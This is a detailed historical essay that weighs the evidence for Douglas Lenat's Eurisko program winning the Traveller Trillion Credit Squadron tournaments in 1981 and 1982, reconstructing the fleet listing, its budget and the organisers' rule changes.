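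Lenat's six rounds of single elimination provide a check on the number of players. Each round removes half of them, so six rounds can reduce at most 64 players to one winner. Seven rounds could handle 128, and 200 players would need eight.

Lenat refers at one point to the entrants in "the final tournament", which might suggest that a larger group had competed in earlier qualifying rounds. But by his account the tournament was his first game, so he at least cannot have come through a qualifier.

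Metz's figure of several hundred is more likely the size of the crowd. The tournament was part of Origins, a national games convention, where many people would have come to play other games or to watch. Lenat told Gladwell that the audience grew as players were knocked out. If the several hundred were not all competitors, Metz's figure is compatible with Lenat's six rounds. Lenat became national champion by beating six opponents in a field of no more than 64.

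### Who kept the 60/40 split

Johnson quoted Lenat at length on how to divide the credit between himself and Eurisko, and Drexler also included the numbers. Hiltzik, Technology Review and Stanford Magazine left them out, so their accounts read as if Eurisko beat people unaided.

Besides dropping the percentage, later retellings simplify Lenat's preparation. Johnson wrote that Lenat gave the program descriptions of 146 Traveller concepts, and Drexler wrote that Lenat supplied the rules, some starting heuristics and a battle simulator. Hiltzik's 2001 account reduces Lenat's month of preparation to feeding Eurisko a 100-page rule book, and Stanford Magazine's version says the program "parsed" the book. Lenat had typed the rules in as units, but a reader of these later accounts could easily conclude that Eurisko read the English text and worked out the game from it.

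Gladwell made the strongest claim, writing that Lenat gave Eurisko no advice and did not steer it towards any strategy. This may be true of the initial instructions, in the sense that Lenat had no strategy of his own to recommend. But as a description of the whole process, it contradicts Lenat's account of his morning reviews.

The LessWrong entry omits the percentages but describes the work they refer to. Lenat removed errors and unpromising heuristics, and sometimes entered new heuristics. This description is probably more useful to most readers than the percentages alone.

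A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, another LessWrong discussion, argued that even 40% gives the program too much credit, because Lenat was trying to promote his software. The commenter also pointed out that Lenat's programs were interactive. One of the rules in AM, for example, raised the priority of any task involving a concept that the user had recently mentioned. A person working with such a program could influence its direction without noticing, just by showing interest in something.

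Lenat's wins are some evidence that Eurisko helped him. Traveller had devoted players who enjoyed its arithmetic, and a newcomer would be unlikely to beat them two years running without some advantage. But the wins can't establish that the advantage was Eurisko's ability to discover heuristics, because any program that could simulate thousands of battles would have let him test far more fleets than his opponents could test by hand.

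### Many accounts, one witness

Finding the same story in six places should raise a reader's confidence only if the reports are at least partly independent. Suppose a witness is ten times as likely to report a win if it happened as if it didn't. One such report multiplies the odds that it happened by 10. A report from a second person who saw the event independently multiplies them by 10 again, for a combined factor of 100. But if the second person only repeats what the first one said, he would have written the same thing whether or not it was true, so the combined factor stays at 10. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any others.

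Nearly all the accounts after 1983 are repetitions in this sense. The interviews are a partial exception because they contain new statements from Lenat that readers can compare with his earlier ones. Johnson's interview mostly agrees with the papers, but Gladwell's conflicts with them on the design of the ships. Comparing these statements tests Lenat's memory and consistency but does not provide an account from a second witness.

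Publication gives Lenat's claim some indirect support, because other people could have objected to it. He said he had won a public event, in front of opponents and referees, and he named the place and the weekend. If someone else had won, that person would have had good reason to complain when the story appeared in the Los Angeles Times or the New Yorker. The participants in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* were willing to criticise. One thought the story overblown and the 1981 fleet illegal, and blamed incompetent refereeing for much of its success. He still accepted that the fleet had won, although he had not competed himself.

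The absence of objections is much weaker evidence for what Eurisko contributed, since none of the opponents had watched it run.

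## The printed record of the 1981 tournament

GDW ran the San Mateo tournament, so it knew who had won without relying on Lenat, and it reported the result in its own magazine within months. Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index*, a catalogue of the magazine's 24 issues, lists "Trillion Credit Squadron Winners" on pages 38 and 39 of issue 10, from 1981. Lenat cited Loren Wiseman, the magazine's editor, as the report's author, but the index gives no author.

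GDW printed 5,242 copies of issue 2 and increased the run to a peak of 12,370 with issue 11, so the report in issue 10 must have reached thousands of Traveller players. They probably included some who had been in San Mateo and were best placed to dispute it.

In the 1995 messages from DaMommio and colleagues, Nick Munn asked whether the magazine had ever published the winning fleets. Mark Clark gave the issue and page numbers, which match the index, but Django Upton said the magazine had never published them. Derek Wildstar, who owned every issue from number 4 onwards, couldn't recall seeing them either, and complained that GDW had done players a disservice by holding the designs back.

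According to Clark, Lenat won at the Origins convention in San Mateo, and GDW called his fleet the "most unique". Clark found no mention of a computer designing the ships, so the report is good evidence that Lenat won, but not that Eurisko designed the fleet.

The main class of ship in the fleet listing is named Eurisko. Pete, a player who had the magazine's listing, uses the same class names in the forum discussion *Eurisko and TCS*. So Lenat had linked the fleet to his program before he published anything about it, though most readers in 1981 would not have recognized the name. The name doesn't show how much of the design work the program did.

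### Three winners in one summer

San Mateo was one of three TCS tournaments that year, according to *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post. Lenat won at Origins in San Mateo, Martin Misciagna at Gen Con East in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, and Mike Moline at Gen Con XIV, near Kenosha, Wisconsin, with no play-off between them. The post doesn't give a source for the names, but the plural "Winners" in the magazine's title is consistent with there being several winners, and "most unique" makes more sense as a comparison between their fleets.

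Lenat wrote that the win made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States, and Drexler called Lenat and his program the national champion. These descriptions need qualifying because Lenat won a tournament at a national convention, and two other people won tournaments in the same game that summer. *Note to Self* describes their fleets as conventional and suggests that Lenat would have beaten them. That is a reasonable guess, since he beat conventional fleets in San Mateo, but nobody played those matches.

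The other entrants had little time to study the game. A participant in the forum discussion *What is a Safari Ship?* quotes a GDW advertisement from issue 9 that announced more than ten new games, including *Trillion Credit Squadron*, for release at the five major summer conventions of 1981. The first of these conventions was only three weeks before Origins.

The same participant infers that entrants must have received the book early, because Lenat was typing in ship data a month before the tournament. The data don't prove this, since the weapons come from *High Guard*, whose second edition had been out since 1980. But Lenat also needed the budget and entry conditions to design a legal fleet, and three weeks would have been very little time for the overnight runs he described. He probably had an early copy of the book or an advance sheet of the conditions.

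### The fleet by class

The listing that players usually discuss online is a transcription. Upton posted it to the mailing list in 1995, after finding it in a much larger file of ship statistics that he had obtained from HIWG, a group of Traveller fans. It gives a profile, a price and some notes for each of six classes:

| Class | Number | Tons each | Hull | Armour | Agility | Main weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
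| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Buffered planetoid | 18 | 2 | Many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Needle or wedge | 11 | 4 | Seven large missile batteries |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Buffered planetoid | 14 | 0 | Spinal meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Needle or wedge | 11 | 0 | Spinal particle accelerator |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Buffered planetoid | 18 | 6 | One large missile battery |
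| Bee | 3 | 99 | Buffered planetoid | 10 | 0 | Two small missile batteries |

Clark was reluctant to post the designs because GDW held the copyright, but his messages summarise them from the magazine, giving the number of ships of each type and their tonnages. He also counted four meson guns and three particle accelerators. His summary agrees with Upton's listing, except that he gave the smallest ships as 100 tons instead of 99. He did not post the profiles or prices, so his summary can't confirm those.

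The notes are also consistent with one another. Each Garter can carry one Wasp, and each Queller can carry one Wasp and one Bee, which gives the fleet room for exactly the seven Wasps and three Bees it contains. None of these ten small ships has a jump drive, the engine for travel between stars, so other ships had to carry them.

Later copies add little support. The versions in *Note to Self* and in collins355's forum thread, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, both have a question mark where the Cisor's crew should be, as Upton's does. They probably all come from one transcription, unless the magazine had the same gap. The listing also contains at least one apparent mistake, a note that fuel tanks "change the agility to 4" for the Garter, whose agility is already 4.

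Some of the commentary on the listing is wrong too. *Note to Self* counts 90 rocks and 6 needle-shaped ships, but the profiles give 89 and 7.

### Reading a ship profile

The profile of the Eurisko class is BA-K952563-J41100-34003-0. Each character after the first two letters encodes one property of the ship. Letters stand for numbers above 9, so A is 10 and B is 11, but I and O are skipped because they look like 1 and 0.

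| Code | Property | Meaning for this ship |
|---|---|---|
| BA | Type | "Battle armoured", in the reading given by *Note to Self* |
| K | Size | 10,000 to 19,999 tons |
| 9 | Hull | Buffered planetoid |
| 5 | Jump drive | Up to 5 parsecs (about 16 light-years) in one jump, with enough fuel |
| 2 | Manoeuvre drive | Acceleration of 2 G |
| 5 | Power plant | Rating 5, which gives 555 energy points at this size |
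| 6 | Computer | Model 6 |
| 3 | Crew | A three-figure number |
| J | Armour | 18 |
| 4 | Sandcasters | Strength 4; they throw up particles that obstruct incoming fire |
| 1 | Meson screen | Strength 1; some protection from meson guns |
| 1 | Nuclear damper | Strength 1; some protection from nuclear missiles |
| 0 | Force field | None |
| 0 | Repulsors | None |
| 3 | Lasers | Strength 3 |
| 4 | Energy weapons | Strength 4 |
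| 0 | Particle accelerator | None |
| 0 | Meson gun | None |
| 3 | Missiles | Strength 3 |
| 0 | Fighter squadrons | None |

Readers have misread two of these codes. collins355 took K as the sign of a planetoid, and another player replied that K is the size and 9 the hull. *Note to Self* gives J as 19, but the correct value is 18 because the sequence skips I. A buffered planetoid starts with 6 points of armour, so the designer bought the other 12. A participant in a discussion between Spinward Flow and other players describes these 12 points as the maximum armour on top of what the rock provides.

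The strengths in the profile are for a single battery. A separate line gives the number of batteries, which for this class is one each of sandcasters, lasers, and energy weapons, and V of missiles. In the normal sequence V means 29, which makes 32 batteries in total. But Lenat wrote that most of his ships had about 50.

A player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* suspected that V had a special meaning in Lenat's fleet, explained in a note that the magazine left out. He tested the idea by rebuilding the ship under the 1980 rules, once with 29 missile batteries and once with 54:

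| | 29 missile batteries | 54 missile batteries | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 108 | 133 | 131 |
| Spare cargo space, tons | 161 | 61 | 8 |
| List price, billions of credits | 12.80 | 12.92 | 13.03 |

The version with 54 is closer to the listing on all three measures. In both reconstructions each extra battery adds one gunner, so a crew of 131 would correspond to 52 missile batteries and 55 batteries in total. This agrees well with Lenat's "50 or so". Another participant was not persuaded, because GDW's own designs used Z first when they needed a special code, but Lenat's main class used V.

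The reconstruction is also evidence of which edition of *High Guard* the tournament used, because its price under the 1980 rules is within 1% of the listed price. Pete had concluded from a quick comparison with the magazine's listing that the fleet used the second edition.

### The entry rules

A player replying to collins355 quotes the conditions for the 1981 tournaments. No ship could use technology above level 12, on a scale where higher levels allow better equipment. The squadron could have at most 200 pilots, and every ship had to be able to accelerate at 1 G. The squadron also had to be able to jump three parsecs (jump-3) and refuel by skimming hydrogen from a gas giant.

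Lenat's fleet met the jump requirement with drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship can discard. A ship needs fuel equal to a tenth of its tonnage for each parsec it jumps. The Eurisko class carries only 555 tons of fuel internally, for the power plant. Its drop tanks hold 5,550 tons and raise its total size to 16,650 tons. A three-parsec jump at that size takes 4,995 tons of fuel, so the tanks hold enough for one jump.

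The listing gives a second profile, K931363, for the ship with its tanks attached. The jump rating drops from 5 to 3 and the manoeuvre rating from 2 to 1, because the same engines are moving 50% more. The Cisor and the Queller also drop to 3 and 1. These are the minimum ratings the entry rules allowed, so whoever chose the size of the tanks evidently had the rules in mind.

Players still disagree about whether this should have qualified. In the discussion that Pete began, one participant called it "egregious drop tank abuse", since no ship in the fleet could jump home after dropping its tanks. Another replied by quoting the rule, and on that wording he is right. It required the squadron to be capable of the jump and any ship without a suitable drive to have a carrier, but it did not require the ships to be able to leave.

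The refuelling rule explains a class that puzzled a mailing-list reader in 1995, who wondered why anyone would bring tankers to a one-off battle. The rule required ships that could skim gas giants, with fuel tanks amounting to at least 10% of the squadron's total. Planetoids can't do this, and only the Garters and Quellers have suitable hulls. According to the listing, the four Garters hold 3,360 tons of fuel and the three Quellers 3,528, out of 52,947 tons for all 96 ships. The Garters alone would have provided only 6.3%, but the two classes together provide 13%, or 10.7% if drop tanks count as well.

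The quoted rule matches Lenat's description in *EURISKO* but not the one in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. The calculation also supports his remark that warships could double as fuel tenders, since the fleet would not have qualified without the Quellers' fuel tanks.

The quoted conditions don't set the 100-ship limit that Lenat gave. The limit may have come from the pilot allowance. If each ship needed two pilots, 200 pilots would be enough for 100 ships, and Lenat's 96 ships would have used 192. The quoted text doesn't state how many pilots a ship needed.

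### Lenat's papers against the listing

Lenat's description in *EURISKO* is accurate on the main points. The six classes add up to 96 ships. Seventy-five are of the main type, with heavy armour, agility 2 and one battery of each minor type, including the single laser.

The listing may also explain why he gave the total as 93 in *The Nature of Heuristics*. By McKinney's account, *High Guard* classes anything under 100 tons as a small craft, not a ship. The three Bees are 99 tons each, and without them the fleet has 93 ships. Both totals may therefore be correct, one counting all craft and the other only ships. The size limits of 95 and 100 that he gave alongside them remain unexplained.

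His idea of a fighter that acts as its own carrier seems to be there too, in the 75 ships of the Eurisko class. These ships carry themselves to the battle and then discard their fuel tanks, while the fighters, the Wasps and Bees, depend on larger ships for transport. One player in *What is a Safari Ship?* calls the class a "self-propelled battle rider", a battle rider being a warship that normally needs another ship to carry it between stars.

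The specialist ships fit Lenat's account less well. He described one tiny, unarmoured ship that was nearly impossible to hit, but the only very agile ships in the listing are the seven Wasps. He may have meant one type of ship, though in *The Nature of Heuristics* he wrote of a couple of such ships. The armour is harder to explain, because the Wasp has an armour rating of 18, the same as the main class. The much smaller Bee is also armoured, and its agility is 0.

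Lenat's ship for destroying such craft is clearly the Queller. It has the enormous accelerator, its engines give the minimum 1 G with tanks attached, and no ship in the fleet has a higher model of computer. But Lenat wrote that the ship had no armour, while the Queller has armour rated 11, though only the Bee has less.

Lenat's story about ships that carried 101 people to survive a crew hit is the hardest to match to the listing. The main class has a crew of 131 and 35 marines, but the listing doesn't make clear whether the marines are part of the 131. The player's reconstruction counts them separately, which would put 166 people aboard. If they are included, the rest of the crew comes to 96, so neither reading gives 101.

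The other known crews are 170 for the Garter, 263 for the Queller, 19 for the Wasp and 2 for the Bee. The Cisor's crew is unknown, but its profile shows that the number has three figures, so 101 is possible. The Cisor also has 95 low berths, which hold people in suspended animation and can be used for a replacement crew. The Garter has one low berth for each crew member and the Queller has 232 for 263, so the Cisor's berths weakly suggest a crew of about 100. The crew trick may therefore have been real but confined to four ships, or it may have belonged to a design that Lenat did not enter.

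Lenat was writing a year later about a fleet he knew well, and he may not have checked each point against the listing, which could explain these discrepancies. By then he had also entered a second fleet, in which most ships had no armour, and he may have mistakenly attributed that detail to the 1981 fleet. Where his account and the listing disagree about a ship's specifications, the listing is the better source because it derives from a record printed in the year of the tournament.

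### Fitting the fleet into the budget

Each player had a budget of 1,000 billion credits. At the listed prices, Lenat's 96 ships cost about 1,227 billion, 23% over budget. Either the fleet was illegal, the listed prices are wrong, or the players didn't pay list price for every ship.

Players who design ships under *High Guard* commonly apply a discount for building several to the same plan. *"Appropriate technology" and trade in Classic Traveller* (Whitchurch, 2014) lists a freighter at 5.537 billion credits, or 4.430 billion (80%) when built in quantity. An architect's fee adds 1%. The reconstruction of the Eurisko class uses the same rates, pricing each ship at 80% of its nominal cost and adding a single charge of 21% for the class to cover the remaining 20% of the first ship's price and the 1% architect's fee.

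These are worked examples by players and not the text of the rule, so they leave some doubt about the discount in force in 1981. If it was 20% on every ship after the first of its class, a class of *n* ships with list price *P* costs

*P* × (1 + 0.8 × (*n* − 1)).

For the Eurisko class, that is 13.030 × (1 + 0.8 × 74), or 784.4 billion. In billions of credits, the whole fleet comes to:

| Class | List price per ship | Class total at list price | Class total with discount |
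|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko (75) | 13.030 | 977.3 | 784.4 |
| Garter (4) | 17.584 | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| Cisor (4) | 22.291 | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| Queller (3) | 27.802 | 83.4 | 72.3 |
| Wasp (7) | 0.897 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Bee (3) | 0.128 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fleet | | 1,226.8 | 997.8 |

The total is 998 billion, just inside the limit. Adding the architect's fee for each class and one full-price set of drop tanks for each of the 86 larger ships brings it to 999.2 billion, which still fits.

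With a 20% discount on repeat ships, the fleet costs just under the budget, as expected if Lenat was trying to use all of it. This is some evidence that 20% was the right rate. Any discount below 19.8% would have put the fleet over budget. At 15%, for example, it would have cost 1,055 billion. At 25% it would have cost 941 billion, leaving Lenat enough for six more of his main ships.

That the total is just under a trillion is also evidence that the transcription is sound. The price of the Eurisko class counts about 60 times in the total, so a copying error that raised it by only 0.3% would have pushed the fleet over a trillion. An error that lowered the price would be harder to detect, because it would only make the fleet look cheaper.

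A participant wrote in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* that the Eurisko class took up over 97% of the budget. That figure comes from multiplying the list price by 75 without applying the discount. It would leave about 23 billion credits for the other 21 ships, which cost about 250 billion at list price. With the discount, the Eurisko class accounts for 78% of the budget.

Lenat had enough money to bring more than 96 ships. After the fees and tanks, he had about 0.8 billion credits left. Four more Bees would have cost 0.4 billion and brought the fleet to 100.

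## The 1982 tournament, the rule changes and the reported threat to cancel

No fleet listing like the one in issue 10 is known for Lenat's second win. FlightCommanderSolitude asked for the fleets of both years in *Eurisko/Doug Lenat*, and Pete later asked other players whether the composition of the 1982 fleet was available anywhere. *Note to Self* still could not locate it in 2025. None of the three cites a results report or an opponent's account. The cover of issue 55 of Space Gamer, a hobby magazine, advertised a report on the Origins convention in 1982. That issue is an obvious place to look, but no player in these discussions cites it for a TCS result.

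Players instead have memories of press coverage. When doomhunk asked for recollections in *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, one participant described an article from a magazine whose name he had forgotten. He recalled small, agile ships in 1981 and heavily armoured ones in 1982, the reverse of Lenat's account. He also recalled that the organisers had forbidden only Eurisko to build small craft in 1982. Another participant doubted that Eurisko had faced any special restriction.

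The 1982 win is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the 1981 win because it comes only from Lenat. He published the claim early enough for the organisers or a rival winner to contradict him, and he had little reason to invent a second title when GDW had already reported the first in print.

### A fast fleet without armour

Lenat described the 1982 tournament in a single paragraph. Like the first, it had six single-elimination rounds. The organisers had banned repairing damaged ships, so a ship that nobody could hit was no longer much use for screening the others. Many of Eurisko's best designs were now illegal or useless, but Lenat wrote that most of the general heuristics it had formed about the game still held.

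One of these was the "nearly extreme" rule, which Eurisko used to design a ship with practically no defence. This ship "filled a key role" in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour. Those ships cannot have had the planetoid hulls of 1981, since even the plainest planetoid hull comes with some armour. In the final, the offensive ships had the same effect as the tiny defensive ship the year before, and the opponent resigned without firing.

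Lenat didn't explain why he resigned. For 1981 he described the whole threat, from the unhittable ship to the endless repairs, and a reader can check it against the rules, but for 1982 he didn't give the number of ships, their profiles or an example of a battle. Crediting the "nearly extreme" rule for this fleet is also odd, because a ship with no armour is at the extreme, not near it. The rule may have applied to other features of the design, but nobody can tell without the profiles.

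### Changes scheduled in advance

Some differences between the two years had nothing to do with Lenat. According to the player who opened *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, the TCS booklet set the maximum technology level at 12 for 1981, 13 for 1982 and 14 for 1983. GDW published the booklet in the summer of 1981, so it had planned the increase before it knew who would win. Pete says the 1982 conditions also allowed more pilots.

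The higher technology level alone could explain much of the new design. A participant in the discussion with Spinward Flow said that at level 12, armour and agility are the two main defences and a designer can't have both. At level 13 power is much cheaper, which makes agility and spinal mounts cheaper too.

A player in *What is a Safari Ship?* tried to guess the 1982 design. His ship has 7,500 tons, agility 6, no armour, 62 missile batteries and a spinal meson gun. It costs 10.2 billion credits with the 20% discount for building in quantity, while the main ship of 1981 cost 10.4 billion with the same discount. He then noticed that Lenat's 1982 fleet had no large weapons, so his guess was wrong. The prices still show that tech level 13 offered the highest possible agility and an enormous gun for slightly less than the slow main ship of 1981.

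Lenat wrote that "the rules changes" had made large weapons much cheaper in 1982. He may have meant only this scheduled step, which applied to all entrants. Any of them could have read about it a year in advance.

The pilot allowance affected the number of ships. *2009 PBEM Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament*, written by *High Guard* players who revived the game, summarises the requirement as one pilot for a craft under 500 tons, two for a ship of up to 20,000 tons, and three for anything larger. At those rates the 1981 fleet needed 189 of its 200 pilots. Lenat had also spent nearly all his money, so extra pilots would have helped only if he could find cheaper ships for them.

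### Housman's draft

The unscheduled changes are harder to trace. The best evidence is Housman's draft, which survives in a copy dated 4 February 1982 from Lenat's computer files. Housman wrote it at the end of 1981. He had tried his proposals in consolation rounds, for players already out of the main event, and expected to run more tournament play in 1982. The draft doesn't give his position at GDW, if he had one.

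Two other people added comments, signed BE and THS. Both had already discussed the changes, since THS twice objected that a proposal differed from what he had expected, and BE referred to conversations with Housman. BE also turned Housman's description of a new battle formation into numbered positions, with a table of which ships could fire at which, the form a programmer would need. The initials alone don't establish that BE was working with Lenat, but if so, Lenat's side had a chance to comment on the 1982 rules while Housman was still writing them.

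Housman worried mainly about games that never ended. Some had run for more than 400 turns, and one passage mentions 550 rounds with no result. Other games were slow, with some players finishing only three rounds in five hours. Most of Lenat's matches in San Mateo lasted a few minutes, so Housman was reacting at least partly to other people's games.

He made 15 proposals:

| | Proposed change | Effect on Lenat's 1981 designs |
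|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit the supply of missiles | Weakens the Eurisko class and the other missile ships, but only in long battles |
| 2 | Make spinal mounts harder to knock out | Helps opponents with big guns, and his own Cisors and Quellers |
| 3 | Limit the time for each turn and score unfinished games by damage | Weakens the threat to restart a battle for ever |
| 4 | Let lucky rolls hit any fighter and get through heavy armour | Weakens the armour of the Eurisko class, and the Wasp if it counts as a fighter |
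| 5 | Destroy a turret battery with one hit instead of weakening it in steps | Removes the use of single batteries to absorb damage |
| 6 | Clarify how turrets and larger weapon bays form batteries | None evident |
| 7 | Abolish repairs during battle | Removes the point of sheltering behind the Wasp |
| 8 | Tighten the ban on robot pilots | None known |
| 9 | Let critical hits and some lucky shots wear armour away | Weakens the Eurisko class and the Wasp |
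| 10 | Penalise ships that use emergency agility | Little; the practice involved ships with cheap computers, which he didn't have |
| 11 | Count only ships that can still jump one parsec when deciding the winner | Excludes the Wasps and Bees, and perhaps the whole fleet |
| 12 | Make each fuel hit cost 1% of a ship's internal fuel | Helps ships with small tanks |
| 13 | Allow power plants in finer sizes | None evident |
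| 14 | Require tugs to handle drop tanks | Adds a large cost for 86 of the 96 ships |
| 15 | Add abandonment of ships, a safe area, and raids on the enemy's reserve | Exposes a slow fleet's reserve to attack |

Housman called missiles "easily the greatest" problem. They cost and weighed nothing, and a turret never ran out of them. Under his rule, each launcher in a turret would hold ten missiles, and a ship could carry more in magazines at 30 to the ton. Ten missiles per launcher would have been more than enough for Lenat's example of a typical battle, which lasted five exchanges of fire. The limit would therefore have ended stalemates without stopping the kind of attack that made Lenat's opponents give up.

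The third proposal would not have helped those opponents either. Housman proposed scoring an unfinished game by dividing the total value of each side's damaged, abandoned and destroyed ships by what that player had spent, with the lower percentage winning. After two exchanges in Lenat's example, the enemy has lost 9 of its 20 ships, or 45% of its fleet's value if they all cost the same. Lenat has lost 26 ships, or about 27% of his fleet's value if all were of the main type, so he would have won on points.

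The proposals most relevant to Lenat's fleet concerned obscure rules. Housman complained that designers were buying a single battery "not to fight with" but to exploit the way the game removed weapons. BE explained that when a ship had several batteries of one type, each hit destroyed one of them, but the last battery lost strength one step at a time. The main ship in the 1981 fleet had one laser battery of strength 3 and one energy-weapon battery of strength 4. If each hit took off one point, the two together could absorb seven hits, but only two under Housman's change. This supports Lenat's remark that the laser was there to absorb damage. Housman wrote of "designers" in the plural, so Lenat was apparently not the only one doing this.

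At the end of a battle, Housman wanted to count only ships with "Jump-1 capability" and enough power to use it. The Eurisko class had the engines, but a ship of 11,100 tons needs 1,110 tons of fuel to jump one parsec, and after dropping its tanks it had 555. If Housman meant fuel as well as engines, none of the 75 main ships would have counted.

Tugs would have been a more ordinary expense. According to Housman's figures, a 500-ton tug with the strongest engines can pull 2,500 tons at the minimum acceleration. The 1981 fleet's drop tanks totaled about 510,000 tons, so they would have needed about 102,000 tons of tugs, roughly the tonnage of nine more ships of the main class. Lenat had almost no money left for tugs.

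Some changes in the draft would not have hurt Lenat. According to a player in *What is a Safari Ship?*, a fuel hit removed 1% of a ship's fuel but never less than 10 tons, so six hits would empty a Wasp, which carried 60 tons. Under Housman's version, it would take 100 hits. The proposal on emergency agility concerned small missile ships with model 1 or 2 computers, while every ship in Lenat's listing had at least a model 6.

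Lenat wrote that the directors were "chagrined" by his win and changed the rules to eliminate the design oddities that Eurisko had found. Housman's draft supports a weaker claim. It mentions neither Lenat nor Eurisko, and it gives general reasons for the changes: repairs were ungainly and unrealistically fast, and unlimited missiles prolonged games. But Housman began by noting that rocks had won tournaments in 1981. If *Note to Self* is right that the winners in New Jersey and Wisconsin had conventional fleets, Lenat's was the only fleet of rocks to win any of the three main tournaments, and Housman must have had it in mind. He may also have meant smaller events, or the runner-up in San Mateo.

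In February 1982, none of the 15 changes was official. Housman planned to keep using them in consolation rounds and to move them into regular play as soon as they became official. The ban on repairs evidently took effect, since Lenat reported it for 1982. Some form of the complaint about emergency agility appears in the later errata at Traveller Wiki.

The rule change on drop tanks went further than Housman had proposed. BE reported that he would accept them if a ship could make the required jump while dropping its tanks and a one-parsec jump while keeping them. The Eurisko class met both conditions, so Housman was still willing to allow such ships at that stage. By October 1982 Lenat knew that the 1983 rules would eliminate drop tanks altogether. Lenat is not the only source for a rule change on drop tanks, since Tom R quotes an addition to the booklet's official errata that prohibits fleets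 from relying on them to meet the jump requirement. The addition gives no reason, but players generally take it as a response to Lenat's fleet, which had used drop tanks this way.

### A week's notice

The claim that the rules changed only a week before the 1982 tournament comes from a 1984 interview, in which Lenat told Johnson that the organisers didn't announce the "final new set of rules" until "a week or so" before play. The LessWrong entry shortens this to a rule change one week before the competition.

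The shortened version is wrong, or at least very misleading. The technology level had been in print for a year, and Lenat had a draft proposing to abolish repairs in his files five months before the tournament. What he told Johnson could still be true, because he would have known which changes were likely but not which ones the organisers would accept.

Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year for the program to arrive at a winning fleet. In Johnson's account, a week was enough in 1982 because the heuristics Eurisko had learned were general enough to carry over to a new version of the game. If Lenat had months to prepare for the likely changes, the second win is much weaker evidence that the heuristics were that general.

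His figures for computing time suggest that he had more than a week. He put the first fleet at about 500 hours and the total by late 1982 at 1,300, which leaves 800. One machine running 12 hours a night would need 67 nights for that, so finishing in a week would have taken nine or ten machines. Both totals are rough, and some of the 800 hours may have gone on experiments between the tournaments, but Eurisko probably did a good deal of work on Traveller before the final rules arrived.

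### Ships that sank themselves

Stanford Magazine's 2002 article is the earliest known source for the story that the 1982 fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. Lenat explained it to Gladwell in 2009, in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Rules and Game Conventions*. Lenat said the new rules had made fleet "agility" one of the criteria for success, so Eurisko decided that any damaged ship "would sink itself", which raised the fleet's agility again.

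This has puzzled players. One person who replied to Pete pointed out that the printed rules don't provide for scuttling a ship, so a tournament rule or a referee must have allowed it. Pete guessed that fleet agility helped a player choose the range, and that Lenat scuttled damaged ships to keep that advantage.

The fifteenth proposal in Housman's draft would fit. It would let a player abandon a damaged ship, which would then take no further part in the battle. It would also make speed more valuable. Ships with an agility at least 2 higher than the enemy fleet's could make "strafing" runs against the enemy's reserve, but would have to return if they lost that lead. BE added that only ships in the battle line, in the reserve or on strafing runs should count towards fleet agility.

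The draft doesn't say whether the slowest ship sets the whole fleet's agility, but suppose it does. A fleet of ships with agility 5 faces an enemy with agility 4 and is safe from strafing. Then a hit reduces one ship to agility 2. The fleet's agility drops to 2, which gives the enemy the lead it needs to attack the reserve. If the owner abandons the damaged ship, the fleet's agility returns to 5 and the strafing has to stop, but Housman's scoring system would count the ship's full original value as a loss.

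Lenat's 2009 memory has a basis in rules that people were discussing at the time, even though he confused the two fleets in the same interview. This makes it unlikely that he or a journalist invented the story. It doesn't confirm that the fleet abandoned or sank any ships in Baltimore, because there is no record that the organisers adopted the proposal for the main event. The proposal was also about abandoning ships, which is less dramatic than sinking them.

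### The threat to end the tournament

The story that the organisers threatened to cancel the tournament also begins with Johnson. Lenat told him that after the second win the organisers were "very unhappy" and "basically asked us not to compete again", saying they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. Lenat said he did not want that to happen, and he did not enter.

By 2009 Lenat was describing a stricter condition, telling Gladwell that the organisers would stop holding the tournament if he merely entered. He said their reason was that having "weird computer-designed fleets" win was not in the spirit of the event. When opening his discussion, doomhunk went further and wrote that the organisers had banned Eurisko, but others corrected him.

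One of those who did so had read somewhere that Lenat received the title of Grand Admiral in return for not playing again. That can't be right if the title is the honorary rank Lenat wrote about, because the abstract of an early report on Eurisko already attributes an honorary admiralship to the 1981 win. A participant in *Rules and Game Conventions* reproduced that abstract.

An organiser could plausibly have asked Lenat to stay away. Another participant in doomhunk's discussion compared Lenat's entry to finding the New York Yankees in an office softball league, which would be fun once but not every year. He thought the other players had become test subjects in an experiment. But Lenat is the only person known to have reported the conversation, and he didn't name the organiser who spoke to him.

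In the version of his paper revised in October 1982, three months after the second tournament, Lenat wrote that the rules for July 1983 would force a complete redesign, and added, "We look forward to the new challenge." He also suggested that the program would have "arrived" when it first failed to win. He wrote as though he expected to enter again. Johnson's article gives the impression that the organisers made their request as soon as Lenat had won. If they did, it is strange that he was still looking forward to the 1983 tournament in October.

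The two accounts don't contradict each other, though. The organisers could have approached him at any time between that October and the following summer, perhaps when he began to prepare a third fleet. They may also have already spoken to him, and he may not have taken it seriously or thought it belonged in a journal article. Nobody from GDW has given its side in these discussions. A participant in Pete's discussion remembered conversations on the subject involving GDW's Loren Wiseman, and said Wiseman would have been the person to ask.

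## How the 1981 fleet worked under the rules, and what players remember

Wiseman died in February 2017. He was a founder of GDW and helped design Traveller, according to *Loren Wiseman*, a notice from SJ Games, a publisher he later worked with. In *CT Only*, the forum discussion he opened about Eurisko and TCS, Pete mentioned finding an interesting comment by Wiseman elsewhere but didn't repeat it. That leaves Housman among the people who ran TCS events, and he wrote about the rules and the kinds of fleet that won but named no winner.

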